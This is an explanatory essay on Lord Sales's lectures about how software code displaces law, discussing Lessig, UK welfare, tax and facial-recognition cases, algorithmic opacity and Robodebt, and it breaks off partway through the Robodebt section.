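# Lord Sales on governance by code and how algorithms can displace law

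## Lord Sales's lectures and the idea that code is law

Governance by code is the ordering of people's rights, choices and access to services by software instead of by rules that people apply. For example, a program may calculate a welfare payment, a bank's model may reject a loan application, and a website's design may determine what its users can post. In his November 2019 lecture *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Philip Sales (Lord Sales), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argued that code is taking over work that law used to do, and that people find code harder than law to question, bend or change. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made a related claim twenty years earlier under the slogan "code is law".

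Sales came to the subject from public law. He became a barrister in 1985 and from 1997 was the government's standing counsel in civil cases. The holder of that post often defends ministers in judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully but does not remake the decision. He joined the High Court in 2008, the Court of Appeal in 2014 and the Supreme Court in January 2019, ten months before the lecture. The UK Supreme Court's official biography, *Lord Sales*, lists him as Deputy President of the court, an office he has held since January 2026.

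The 2019 text is the Sir Henry Brooke Lecture, which Sales gave in London on 12 November for BAILII, a free online library of British and Irish law. A revised version appeared in the journal *Judicial Review* in 2020, and Sales (2021), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, reworked it for the American journal *Judicature*. He has come back to the subject at least four times since:

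- On 24 April 2023 he spoke to information lawyers about administrative law and data protection law as rival ways of regulating automated government, in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023).
- In September 2024, at a conference in Prato, he went through the working rules of judicial review one by one to see how each would cope with automation, in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024).
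- On 7 August 2025, in Singapore, he compared voluntary guidance, data protection law, the EU's AI Act and court challenges as means of protecting the same values, in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025).
- On 5 November 2025 he took much of the Prato paper to the government's own lawyers, in *AI and Public Law* (2025).

Sales had already set out the whole argument in 2019. He observes that law resembles an algorithm, because given facts lead by logical steps to a given legal result. But people apply the law, and the open texture of words such as "fair" leaves them room for values that are not stated in the rule. Code removes that room. A player cannot make a move outside the rules in a computer game of Patience, and a running program has no equivalent of what Aristotle called equity, the correction of a general rule in a case its author did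 not foresee. The coded rule becomes fixed, along with the unspoken biases of the people who wrote it. Ignorance and secrecy make this rigidity worse, because lawyers and the public know little about code, and the firms that write it keep it secret for commercial reasons, even as governments hand them the design of public services. Legislatures, courts and citizens lose control over rules that govern daily life. Sales argues that individual rights will not be enough for people who cannot find out how a system treats them, so he wants a public commission of coders, lawyers and ethicists with confidential access to code, and scrutiny of systems both before and after they go into use.

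Sales does not oppose automation. In 2019 he wanted law to "go with the flow and channel it", and he expected automation to bring cheaper credit and insurance, quicker courts and perhaps more generous benefits. By 2024 he was arguing that public lawyers should embrace digital government.

### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

Sales's 2019 lecture was mainly about algorithms and turned to AI only at the end. He uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules that a computer follows in logical steps. He describes AI as "self-directed and self-adaptive computer activity", in which the machine analyses a situation, learns from data and produces answers that its programmers may not foresee or control. He concedes that there is no sharp line between the two. The distinction matters to a lawyer because a person chose each step of an algorithm, whereas with AI the machine seems to come between any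 human choice and the result.

In the Singapore case *B2C2 v Quoine*, a currency trader's program and a trading platform's program interacted after a glitch, and the trader bought currency at about 1/250th of its true value. The platform wanted to undo the trades, partly on the ground of mistake. But two programs had made the contracts, and a program cannot be mistaken in the sense used in contract law. The judge therefore looked at what the programmers had known and expected, although neither had taken part in the trades, and ruled against the platform. As *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* records, a majority on appeal followed the same method in 2020. One judge dissented because he thought the law should give relief wherever an honest and reasonable trader would at once have seen a fundamental error. Sales expects the method to stop making sense once programs operate independently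 enough, because there will be no programmer's expectation to examine.

Sales's definitions of algorithms and AI have become plainer over time. The 2021 article borrows from the technology press, describing an algorithm as a "coded recipe" that runs when something triggers it, and AI as a configuration of algorithms that can modify themselves and create new ones in response to data. The Singapore lecture explains the difference most clearly, using an imagined grant to help pensioners with their electricity bills, in which a program checks eligibility by the logic "if A, then B". Sales calls this automation but not properly AI, because an AI program learns what to do by working through large amounts of data. From 2024 onwards he uses the term automated decision-making (ADM) to cover both, and in November 2025 he gave a computerised decision tree as a simple example of ADM.

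The wider term reflects a change in what Sales was discussing. In 2019 he said that algorithms, as opposed to AI, were "where we are located at the present". Six years later he described how large language models, which produce human-like text in reply to ordinary requests, had put AI within reach of civil servants with no technical training. He cited a 2024 National Audit Office survey in which 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI, though few yet used it widely. His complaint about rigidity fits a written rule better than a model that has learned from examples, but his other complaint, that people cannot see or understand what governs them, fits the model better.

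### Four constraints on one act

Lessig published *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* in 1999 and a revised edition, *Code: Version 2.0*, in 2006. He argued that the internet's own software already regulated it, and that companies and governments could both change that software to suit their purposes. Many early internet enthusiasts had believed that nobody could regulate it. Lessig's argument began with four things that restrain a person. Law restrains by threatening a penalty, social norms through other people's disapproval, and markets through price. He called the fourth constraint architecture, meaning the way the physical or built world makes an act easy, hard or impossible.

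A driver who wants to do 50 miles an hour on a residential street with a limit of 30 faces four constraints. Under the law, the driver risks a fine and, for persistent speeding, loss of the licence. Social norms operate through the passenger who complains and the neighbours who glare. The market constraint is the higher premium that insurers charge drivers with convictions, and the architectural constraint is a row of speed humps. Lessig considers the constraints' effects on one another as important as the list itself. For example, a government can leave the speed limit alone and pay for the humps, or for a campaign that makes speeding shameful.

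Speed humps slow drivers at any hour without a police officer present. They also slow ambulances, which British law allows to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Whoever ordered the humps settled, perhaps without thinking about it, how to weigh the need to let ambulances through quickly against the safety of children on the pavement.

Online, the architecture is code. A designer who requires users to give a real name before posting has chosen accountability over anonymity, and users encounter that choice as a box they have to fill in. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Algorithmic Regulation*, Fortes, Baquero and Restrepo Amariles (2022) argue from Lessig's thesis that if code is law, control of code is power, and that governments can regulate people indirectly by influencing how others write it. How far governments can do so depends on the technology's design and its plasticity, meaning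 how easily someone can alter it.

Fortes and colleagues think code deserves the name of law, on a realist view they take from the American jurist Karl Llewellyn. Llewellyn focused on what law does, and treated a legal rule as a command together with a predicted consequence. An algorithm has the same two parts, so it can do the same job. Fortes and colleagues also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's account of regulation as three functions: setting a standard, gathering information and modifying behaviour. A car that reads the local speed limit, measures its own speed and holds the engine back performs all three. But a legal rule is addressed to somebody who could break it. A driver who passes a 30 sign at 50 has disobeyed, and may tell a court that there was an injured child in the back seat. The car's software gives no order that anyone could disobey. "Code is law" is therefore more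 convincing as a claim about code's effects than about what kind of thing code is. In 2019 Sales wrote, more cautiously, of places where "coding takes the place of law".

### How close Sales stands to Lessig

Lessig's name appears nowhere in the 2019 lecture, the 70 notes to the 2021 article, or the texts of April 2023, September 2024 and August 2025. On that evidence, Lord Sales's link to Lessig is a similarity of ideas.

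Among Sales's references, the closest to the slogan is Yeung's article "Regulation by Blockchain" (2019), whose subtitle describes a contest between "the Code of Law" and "Code as Law". A blockchain is a shared digital ledger that its users maintain without a central authority, and some of them hope it will free money and contracts from the state. Sales cites Yeung in a footnote, and only on virtual currencies, to support the point that such schemes will continue to interact with national legal systems and that states will not simply retreat. Yeung describes three ways in which blockchain systems and state law may interact. She compares "hostile evasion" to a game of cat and mouse and "efficient alignment" to a patriarchal marriage. The third is an "uneasy co-existence", in which people use code to coordinate directly with one another and so avoid some of the friction of legal process. Sales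 uses none of this in his general argument about rigidity.

Sales came closer to the idea that code is law in 2023, when he compared algorithms with the policies that public bodies adopt to guide their officials. An algorithm is more flexible than a policy because it can weigh millions of factors that no policy document would list. But its outcome is completely determined, whereas an official can depart from a policy, and in this respect, he said, algorithms are "more akin to law itself". This seems to conflict with the 2019 lecture, in which he saw a problem with code being more fixed than law. The two remarks are consistent if "law" means the enacted text in 2023 and the text as judges and officials apply it in 2019.

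Sales and Lessig largely agree on the politics of code. Sales holds that human beings devise it, that it reflects their prejudices and interests, and that its content is "inevitably" a political matter. But the two have different worries. Lessig insists that people made code and can remake it, so a society that dislikes the rules of its software can demand others. Sales fears "losing a sense of code as something malleable, changeable, potentially flawed". He thinks coding is becoming as important as nature in supplying the material conditions of life, and people seldom think to challenge nature. Lessig called this habit of mind "is-ism", the error of confusing how cyberspace is with how it has to be, and he treated it as a mistake that a good argument could correct. Sales thinks that living under code gradually instils the habit, and he compares people to the frog that fails to notice the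 water heating up. If he is right, engineers' ability to rewrite the program is not enough, because fewer and fewer people would think to ask them to do it.

### Force and technological management

Sales relies on *Future Politics* (2018), by the barrister and writer Jamie Susskind, to explain the mechanism behind this fear. Susskind calls one form of digital power "force". In Sales's summary, algorithms that control people's activity force certain actions on them, with no alternative. This differs from a threat, which still leaves its target a choice, if an unpleasant one. Fortes and colleagues, discussing Susskind's book, give the example of a car that cannot exceed the speed limit.

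Besides force, Susskind describes scrutiny, the power that comes from watching people, and perception-control, the power to shape what they see and think about. Sales's argument relies on perception-control as much as on force. Force explains why the Patience player cannot try out a new rule, while perception-control explains why, after enough games, the idea no longer occurs to the player. Sales's image of thought running along "tram-rails written in code" comes from perception-control. Susskind proposes a new separation of powers, under which no firm could monopolise any of these forms of power or hold significant control over more than one.

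Roger Brownsword, an English legal theorist, distinguishes three relations between technology and legal rules that Sales tends to treat as one. Speeding illustrates all three. Technology may assist the people who apply a rule, as when a camera supplies a photograph and a police officer decides whether to prosecute. It may apply the rule by itself, as when the system reads the number plate and posts the fine. Or it may make the breach impossible, as the speed-limited car does, so that nobody has to apply the rule. Brownsword calls this last arrangement technological management.

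Sales's later lectures deal almost entirely with the camera and the automatic fine. In 2023 he graded systems by whether a human is "in the loop" and takes the decision with a machine's help, "over the loop" and steps in when necessary, or out of it altogether. He doubted that an automatic parking fine offends anyone's dignity, at least if the motorist can challenge it and plead special reasons. All three grades presuppose a decision, but technological management often involves none. The 2019 lecture gives the commercial example of a smart contract, an agreement that software carries out automatically. If a customer's payment fails to register on time, the computer shuts off the service. A motorist can appeal against a fine, but one whose car will not accelerate has nothing to appeal against except a design choice that an engineer may have made years before, at a company that is not ordinarily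 subject to judicial review.

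## How code fixes rules and hides choices of value

In his 2019 account, Sales describes law and algorithms as similar in form but different in how they change. In both, if factors A, B and C are present, result Z follows. Parliament can amend a statute and a firm can release a new version of its software, but law also changes while people are applying it. When the usual answer to a case offends the moral standards of the day, a judge can give a slightly different one, and later judges can follow it. Sales thinks that most legal development outside legislation has come from small shifts like this. Software does not develop this way, because a running program cannot adjust its answer slightly to reach a better one.

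Sales takes the Patience example from Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the legal profession. Someone playing with real cards can break the rules by putting a red seven on a red eight to see whether that improves the game. If it does, they have a new version of Patience. On a computer, the card slides back. The player can give up or write to the software company, but cannot try the change.

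Code is also a closed system, in that a fact has no effect unless the programmer provided for it. Legal rules are more open, and even detailed statutes leave room for values that their wording does not mention. Under section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998, for example, British courts must read legislation compatibly with human rights wherever they can. To put "within a reasonable time" into a conventional program, a programmer must replace it with something a computer can test, such as 28 days. The phrase then loses its open texture, and the programmer's opinion of what is reasonable becomes the rule. People who see only the result on a screen have little reason to suspect that it depends on someone's opinion.

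Aristotle's equity, or *epieikeia*, needs someone who is present when a rule applies and who knows its purpose. Equity deals with cases that nobody foresaw, so the exceptions a programmer writes in advance cannot replace it. Sales described equity in code as "far harder" under the conditions of 2019, but not as impossible.

### A month with two paydays

The English Court of Appeal's decision in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), about paydays and universal credit, shows most of this happening. Universal credit is a British benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work, and a computer calculates each award monthly. A claimant's month, called an assessment period, starts on the date of her first claim, so it may run from the 12th to the 11th. Under regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013, the computer counted the wages she received in that period,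 whenever she had earned them. Parents could earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before losing 63p of benefit for every further £1 of wages.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, claimed universal credit on 31 August 2017. Her assessment periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. The school paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. In 2018, 30 March was Good Friday and 31 March was a Saturday, so she received her March wage on Thursday 29 March. Her February wage had arrived on 28 February, so both wages fell in the same assessment period. She received no wage in the next period.

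Her work allowance was £192 and her maximum award about £950, which gives these figures:

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Deduction (63% of wages above £192) | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payday | £472 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two paydays | £944 | £473.76 | £476.24 |
| No payday | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Her real awards were close to these: about £750, about £480 and a little over £900. Two ordinary months would have brought her £1,547.20 in benefit, while a double month followed by an empty one brought £1,426.24. The difference, £120.96, is 63% of one work allowance. She lost that allowance for good because she had no wages to set it against in the empty month. By the court's calendar, a claimant with her dates lost four allowances in 2018, which reduced her benefit by £483.84. Johnson told the judges she was losing about £500 a year.

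The swings from month to month were themselves harmful. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and relied on food banks. Claire Woods turned down a promotion and went to work for a livestock auctioneer that was willing to pay her in the first week of the month. Perhaps 85,000 claimants had the same problem.

The regulation required a calculation "based on" the amounts received and "in respect of" an assessment period. The lower court thought this wording allowed an adjustment when a wage plainly belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal rejected this flexible reading, "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose reasoned that the government had designed the regulation so that a computer could do the calculation without an official's judgment. If wages paid early called for an adjustment, so might a bonus for six months' sales or a builder's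 lump sum, and somebody would have to examine each one.

In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, the legal scholar Meers traces the double counting to the design of the computer system. But the same rule was in the regulations, so an official calculating by hand would have had to reach the same figure. The drafters had written the law as if it were code, so code did not displace law in this case. In his 2025 Singapore lecture, Sales uses the case as an example of a government oversimplifying a policy so that a machine can run it. He compares it, on a small scale, to the failures in James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about grand official schemes to improve people's lives.

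Johnson and the other claimants still won, on narrow grounds. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable minister would have gone on refusing to make an exception for people whose regular monthly wage came early because of a weekend or bank holiday. It did not hold that regulation 54, automation or universal credit was irrational. Rose accepted that a scheme for millions of people needs clear lines and will produce hard cases, and Lord Justice Underhill added that the decision turned on "its own very particular circumstances". Sales's summary, in which the court found "the system" irrational, is therefore broader than the ruling. His conclusion that courts are unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency before the rights of individual claimants also needs some caution. The judges did give way to efficiency when interpreting the regulation, and refused to only over an exception that they thought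 would cost little.

The government had spent £1.3 billion on the computer system by 2018. The official in charge said that a program able to amend assessment periods would need a complete rebuild, costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. A colleague said a solution would cost at least about £7.35 million, and estimated that correcting a single case by hand would take an hour and a half. Rose did not believe that the program was so hard to change. The department had amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer", and a calendar shows years ahead which paydays will move. In 2012, officials had even told a minister that they were working on thresholds to pick out unusual changes in earnings. The people who ran the system insisted that it could not reasonably be changed, and a court had to tell them otherwise, which is good evidence for Sales's fear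 that people stop seeing code as something they can alter.

It is harder to say whose values the program reflected. The government's barrister accepted that the effect on these claimants was arbitrary and that no policy required it. Rose found no evidence in the papers that anyone had raised the problem with a minister. In practice the scheme put simple inputs ahead of a steady income for these families, but apparently nobody had deliberately chosen that priority.

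Officials could still apply some equity outside the program. The benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits, does not apply to people who earn enough, but a month with no pay could make a working claimant look unemployed. Officials found a workaround after people complained. The department did not apply the Court of Appeal's ruling to everyone immediately. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal set aside as unlawful four decisions on another claimant's universal credit, two of which the department had made after the Court of Appeal's order.

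### The computer that read a tax return

Sales dealt with a similar problem a year later as a judge in the UK Supreme Court case *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Tooth* (2021). Mr Tooth had joined a tax avoidance scheme and wanted to claim an employment-related loss from it. The tax authority had approved the software he used, but a fault in it stopped him from entering the loss in the right place. The software's engineers advised him to put it in another box and explain why in one of the form's "white spaces" for comments. He put it under partnership income and wrote beside it that it was really an employment loss.

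The Revenue thought from the start that the scheme did not work, but it failed to open the appropriate enquiry. To reopen the matter in 2014 it had to show a "deliberate inaccuracy" in the return. More than £475,000 in tax was at stake, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court refuses HMRC appeal seeking over £475,000 in unpaid tax*. The Revenue argued that a computer would read the return first, that computers look at each box separately, and that the partnership box was false when taken alone. Sales and Lord Briggs rejected this in a joint judgment, with which the other three judges agreed. They held that a reader has to take a document as a whole, and that the Revenue's decision to have a computer read it first did not alter its meaning. Sales said in his 2023 lecture that, realistically, the computer had simply made a mistake.

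*Johnson* and *Tooth* seem to conflict. In *Johnson*, the requirements of a computer system helped to settle what a regulation meant, but the meaning of the tax return in *Tooth* did not depend on how a computer handled it. The cases probably differ because the makers of regulation 54 planned for automation from the start, and a court must consider a law's purpose, whereas the Revenue's computer was only an office arrangement. If so, judges can restore a human reading where the legislation leaves room for one. Once a government writes a system's technical requirements into the law, claimants have to rely on harder arguments such as irrationality, which has a very high threshold.

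### Values that nobody wrote down

A system that learns from examples may contain assumptions that nobody put there, whereas somebody put in every assumption in a conventional program, even if without noticing. Sales mentions a hypothetical program that learns to grade essays from human examiners' marks. If the examiners were prejudiced against turns of phrase common in one social group, the program will learn to treat those phrases as faults. Without human help, it cannot distinguish correlations it ought to use from those it ought to ignore.

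From this he developed a puzzle about discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, and a public body generally cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage, and it is lawful if the body can justify it.

Durham police had a program, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, that used 34 pieces of information, including age, gender and postcode, to predict whether a person would offend in the next two years. Suppose a similar tool learns that men reoffend more often than women, and so gives a man a higher score than a woman with an identical record. The tool's overall aim, accurate prediction, is neutral, so any disadvantage to men looks like indirect discrimination, which the police could try to justify. But the man has a higher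 score because he is a man, which looks like direct discrimination, for which no justification is available.

Sales leaves the puzzle open. Deleting gender from the data does not solve it, because a model can reach much the same result through other information correlated with gender. The puzzle is a better example of a hidden choice of value than anything in his 2019 lecture. A police officer who added points for being male would have to defend doing so. Someone who tells a program to predict as accurately as possible makes a similar choice, because they put accuracy ahead of judging each person apart from their group, but their instruction does not mention gender.

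### How new the problem is

Sales compares code with law at its most flexible, when a judge decides a hard case. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2025), Ződi and Bódig warn against treating this as the whole of law. They are replying to legal theorists including Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". They think these theorists sometimes confuse modern state law with its older parts, such as contract, crime and the law of accidents, where people have wide freedom in how they comply and courts adjust the rules as disputes arise.

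Much of modern law sets specific requirements. For example, a landlord may have to fit a fire alarm of a certain specification, whereas a general duty not to injure people by carelessness would leave the landlord to decide what precautions to take. Ződi and Bódig call such specific rules compliance regulation. It has roots in the factory laws of the nineteenth century, and governments adopted it on a mass scale in the 1960s and 1970s. These rules convert easily into checklists and checklists into programs, so on this view code continues something that governments were already doing.

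Ződi and Bódig also deny that code removes people from regulation. Brownsword gives the example of golf carts whose satellite controls keep them on the path. Players used to obey a rule that penalised them for straying. With the new carts, players have no such rule to obey, but the law can still regulate whoever sets up the carts. Ződi and Bódig therefore think that rules now guide designers and owners instead of users.

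Their article covers only technological management, meaning code that makes a breach impossible, and not automated decisions, but their history fits *Johnson* fairly well. Regulation 54 was a rigid rule drafted for mass processing, and Underhill remarked that the case for clear lines would be just as good without computers. So the rigidity is less new than Sales suggests, though it may be getting worse. Ződi and Bódig accept that when code makes violations impossible, disputes dwindle and courts lose some of their power to steer the law. This is close to Sales's point about small shifts, because a judge cannot adjust a rule that nobody can break.

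### Consistency and hard cases

People can also misuse their freedom to depart from rules, a risk Sales gave more weight in 2023 than in 2019. An official who handles immigration or welfare claims cannot check each decision against all the earlier ones, and may act on a whim without knowing it. Automation, he said, "converts acts of will into the operation of a code of rules", as the rule of law requires. He also cited research in which the Durham tool predicted reoffending better than experienced officers did. In Singapore Sales went further and suggested that AI could take in more of each citizen's circumstances than an official can, which would make decisions less rigid, though at the risk of constant surveillance.

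*Johnson* shows that consistency can spread an error widely but also make it easier to prove and correct. The computer repeated one error across tens of thousands of households, but so regularly that the judges could set it out in a calendar and deal with it in a single ruling. The same number of scattered mistakes by individual officials would have been much harder to prove. There is also no safe way to simplify. Australia's Robodebt program, used to find overpaid welfare, did roughly the reverse of regulation 54 and spread people's incomes evenly across reporting periods. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people.

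In 2019, Sales allowed that AI might one day supply the missing equity. Machines might learn to recognise hard cases and pass them to a person, or decide them as well as a human judge. He thought both tasks come down to pattern recognition, which AI is likely to manage. "But we are not there yet," he added.

Large language models have changed part of this because they accept instructions in ordinary language. A programmer no longer has to turn "reasonable" into a number before a computer can use it. Such a model could read the note in Mr Tooth's white space, or detect that a claimant's two wages had arrived 29 days apart and flag this for an official. The Revenue's argument in *Tooth*, that computers do not interpret things in context, is out of date as a general statement about computers.

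This may not amount to equity. Aristotle's hard case is one that the lawmaker did not foresee, so past decisions may contain few patterns to recognise. Someone also needs the authority to depart from the rule and the judgment to see that it has gone wrong. In 2023 Sales doubted that a system could update itself from court rulings, because there are too few to learn from. A language model eases that difficulty because an official can give it the text of a new judgment, though the official still has to do so. But a model that can depart from a rule for a good reason can also do so for a bad one, or treat two similar people differently. This could reduce consistency, which was one of the main reasons for automating.

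The freezing argument is therefore strongest for written rules that run with no official at the point of application, such as the universal credit calculation, and for devices like the golf cart. It needs some adjustment for a tool trained on past cases. Ződi and Bódig borrow the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt's distinction between "code-driven law", which puts norms into code, and "data-driven law", which predicts legal judgments. She published it in a chapter subtitled "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past". A risk tool like Durham's belongs nearer the data-driven end. Nobody wrote down its rule, but it will keep repeating the patterns in its data until somebody retrains it. Language models are the least rigid of these systems and perhaps the best at hiding values, because the standard a model applies to the word "fair" is not written anywhere that a lawyer, or even its programmer,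 could look it up.

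## How control passes from legislatures and courts to those who write the code

Even where a programmer has written a standard down, hardly anyone outside the company that made the program can examine it. In 2019, Sales blamed this on the ignorance of lawyers and the public, including his own ("I speak for myself, but I am not alone"), and on commercial secrecy, which outsourcing makes worse. Governments hire technology firms because they think they lack the skill to build digital services themselves. A department that outsourced a system will therefore probably struggle to check it, and the MPs who scrutinise the department are unlikely to do better. Citizens who have never seen a rule cannot object to it. A company's engineers therefore decide how a public power works in practice, and Sales concluded that "democratic control of law and the public sphere is being lost".

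Control can pass to those who write the code without anyone intending it. Sales quotes the writer James Williams, who blames the dynamics of complex systems more often than any person's decision. This is awkward for lawyers, who are used to looking for someone responsible.

### Three forms of opacity

In his 2023 lecture, Sales restated the problem using a 2016 article by the technology researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three forms of opacity. Opacity is intentional when developers conceal how a system works to protect their intellectual property. It may also come from technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code. It is intrinsic when a machine-learning system is so complex that even its designers cannot follow how it reaches a result.

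These forms of opacity can overlap. The Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning tool to flag requests for benefit advances that look fraudulent, for caseworkers to review. A claimant whose request is flagged may be unable to find out why because the department will not release the details (intentional opacity), because she could not understand them (technical illiteracy), or because nobody can say why the model connects her circumstances with fraud (intrinsic opacity). A court can order disclosure to deal with intentional opacity and hear an expert to deal with technical illiteracy, but neither step does much about intrinsic opacity.

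When a system is intrinsically opaque, even the people who write its code do not fully control it, because they cannot explain it. Sales mentions AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a grandmaster at the board game Go in 2016. Its programmer could not explain how it had devised its strategies. The employer of such a system's engineers decides whether to sell it, and the engineers still choose its data and objective, but they have less control over it than a programmer has over a benefits calculation.

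### Experts, companies and customers

Sales relies on *How Democracy Ends* (2018), by the political scientist David Runciman, to explain the effect on democracy. Runciman thinks modern democracy has appealed to people because it gives them a voice, and with it some respect, and because over time it has offered them a share in peace and prosperity. He argues that these two benefits are separating, because solving common problems increasingly depends on technical knowledge that most voters do not have. Sales sees the spread of algorithms and AI as an important part of this drift towards rule by experts.

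Voters' inability to check code leads to private control only where no public body has both the expertise and the access to check it for them. Most voters cannot check a drug company's chemistry either, but nobody concludes that drug companies govern them, because a public regulator examines the evidence on their behalf. Sales in effect accepts this point, since his proposed algorithm commission would have the expertise and access to check code.

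Sales's evidence on outsourcing comes from Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019) examines the "digital welfare state", in which governments use data and software to decide who receives benefits and to watch recipients. Alston argued that big technology companies operate in an "almost human rights-free zone", and that this is especially worrying when they design, build and even run parts of the welfare system. In South Africa, for example, where about a third of the population receives social grants, the government agency responsible hired a private company in 2012 to distribute them. The company collected recipients' fingerprints and issued them with debit cards linked to bank accounts. Sales also draws on Alston's point that governments hesitate to regulate technology firms for fear of stifling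 innovation.

Alston's report also contains a different explanation, which Sales uses less. Alston calls the digital changes politically driven, and points out that governments have often introduced them alongside deep cuts to welfare budgets, narrower eligibility and harsher penalties. On this account, claimants lose control, while ministers keep it from engineers and use the technology to make their own policies look neutral and scientific. Jamie Susskind expects both the state and the big technology firms to gain power.

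Sales thinks digital services may be reversing what the Victorian legal historian Sir Henry Maine described as the progress of law from status to contract. People's rights had once depended on the position they were born into, and came to depend on agreements they chose to make. A platform typically offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, so all its users have the same position under terms they did not negotiate. To take part in a growing share of social life, they must hand over personal data and accept that the company excludes much of its legal responsibility. Sales cites the legal scholar Margaret Radin, who calls such terms "Massively Distributed Boilerplate" and argues that they strip people of ordinary legal remedies.

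In public services, Sales fears a movement "from citizen to consumer and then on to serf". Maine's idea fits this less well, because welfare claimants have always had a status and never negotiated the terms of their benefits. A claimant stands to lose the official to whom she could explain her circumstances. But Sales's complaint about lack of choice applies more strongly to her than to the user of a platform, because she cannot choose another provider.

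### Rights that people cannot use

Sales thinks stronger individual rights against automated decisions are valuable but "will not be enough" if people know too little to use them. To challenge a decision, a person must first discover that a computer took part in it, then find out roughly how, and obtain evidence that it went wrong. In his 2025 lecture to government lawyers, Sales added that a claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at most. He thought it could be very difficult to build a case against an opaque system in that time.

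British experience since 2019 largely supports him. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, reports that there have been very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK in ten years, although automation is common in government. Data protection law gives people rights to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions and some protection against decisions that a computer takes alone. Sinclair knows of no UK court decision in which anyone has successfully relied on these rights. If a department replies that an official reviewed the result, the claimant has almost no means of proving that the review was a formality. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has not made up for this. The Commissioner issued two fines under that law in 2024/25, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 200.

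Sinclair also describes a case in which the state, rather than a firm, insisted on secrecy. The Home Office uses an automated tool to select couples whose marriages it will investigate as possible shams. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained some information about the tool, but the department had blacked out much of its assessment of how the tool affected different groups. The charity requested the selection criteria under freedom of information law. The Home Office refused, saying disclosure would harm immigration control or crime prevention, and two tribunals agreed. A couple can therefore be investigated under criteria that neither they nor their lawyers can see. Sales's argument relies on commercial secrecy, but governments have their own reasons to hide how they choose whom to investigate.

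### Suppliers' secrets in court

The Court of Appeal dealt with commercial secrecy in *Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police had begun a trial of live facial recognition in April 2017. Cameras scanned faces in public places, and software compared them with a watchlist drawn from police images. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments of the system. He lost in the Divisional Court but won on appeal.

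One of his successful arguments concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A computer science professor gave evidence that the accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on the faces used to train it. A senior employee of the software company replied that the training set contained "roughly equal quantities of male and female faces" and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was confidential. The Divisional Court had thought the police did not need to do more, because they had no evidence of bias when they used the system. But as Sales explained in Singapore, the Court of Appeal held that the police had to make active enquiries despite the supplier's wish for confidentiality, and that they had failed to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software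 was free of unacceptable bias.

This is good evidence that commercial secrecy does not put code beyond the reach of judges. The court could find the police at fault without seeing the training data, because they had not checked for bias. A supplier that refuses to allow such checks now risks losing public customers. However, the company kept its secret, and the court did not decide whether the software was biased. The equality duty also concerns discrimination, so it would not necessarily help someone who complained that a system was unreliable for everybody.

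Bridges also argued successfully that the rules breached the right to private life by leaving individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras. The problem was excessive human discretion rather than the rigidity of code that worried Sales in 2019, and the police could correct it by writing better rules. New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports that the Divisional Court has since upheld police use of live facial recognition because clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed it.

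The Supreme Court of Wisconsin was more tolerant of secrecy in *Wisconsin v Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison for six years had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses data about other offenders to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its maker treated the method of calculation as a trade secret. Loomis argued that it was unfair to sentence him with the help of a score he could not examine.

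The court upheld the sentence. According to Sales, it gave great weight to the fact that a judge made the final decision and that Loomis could "review and challenge the risk scores" before that judge. It described the score as "not determinative". Disputed evidence suggested that the program was more likely to err against black defendants, but the court thought it enough to warn sentencing judges of this. One justice considered the court's inability to understand how the program worked a significant problem.

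The right to challenge the score was of limited use to Loomis. He could point out a mistake in the information about him, such as a wrong criminal record, but he could not show that the program gave some fact too much weight without knowing what weight it gave. The judge did not know the weights either. Sales warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, and a judge with only a score and a general warning may struggle to know how far to discount the score. *Loomis* therefore fits Sales's fears better than *Bridges* does. A private company's undisclosed method played some part in a criminal sentence, and the court accepted this because a human judge imposed the sentence.

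### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not depend on a trade secret, used income averaging to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half, the system divided her annual income by 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each. She then appeared to have been earning while on benefit, and the system could raise a debt against her although she had reported everything correctly.

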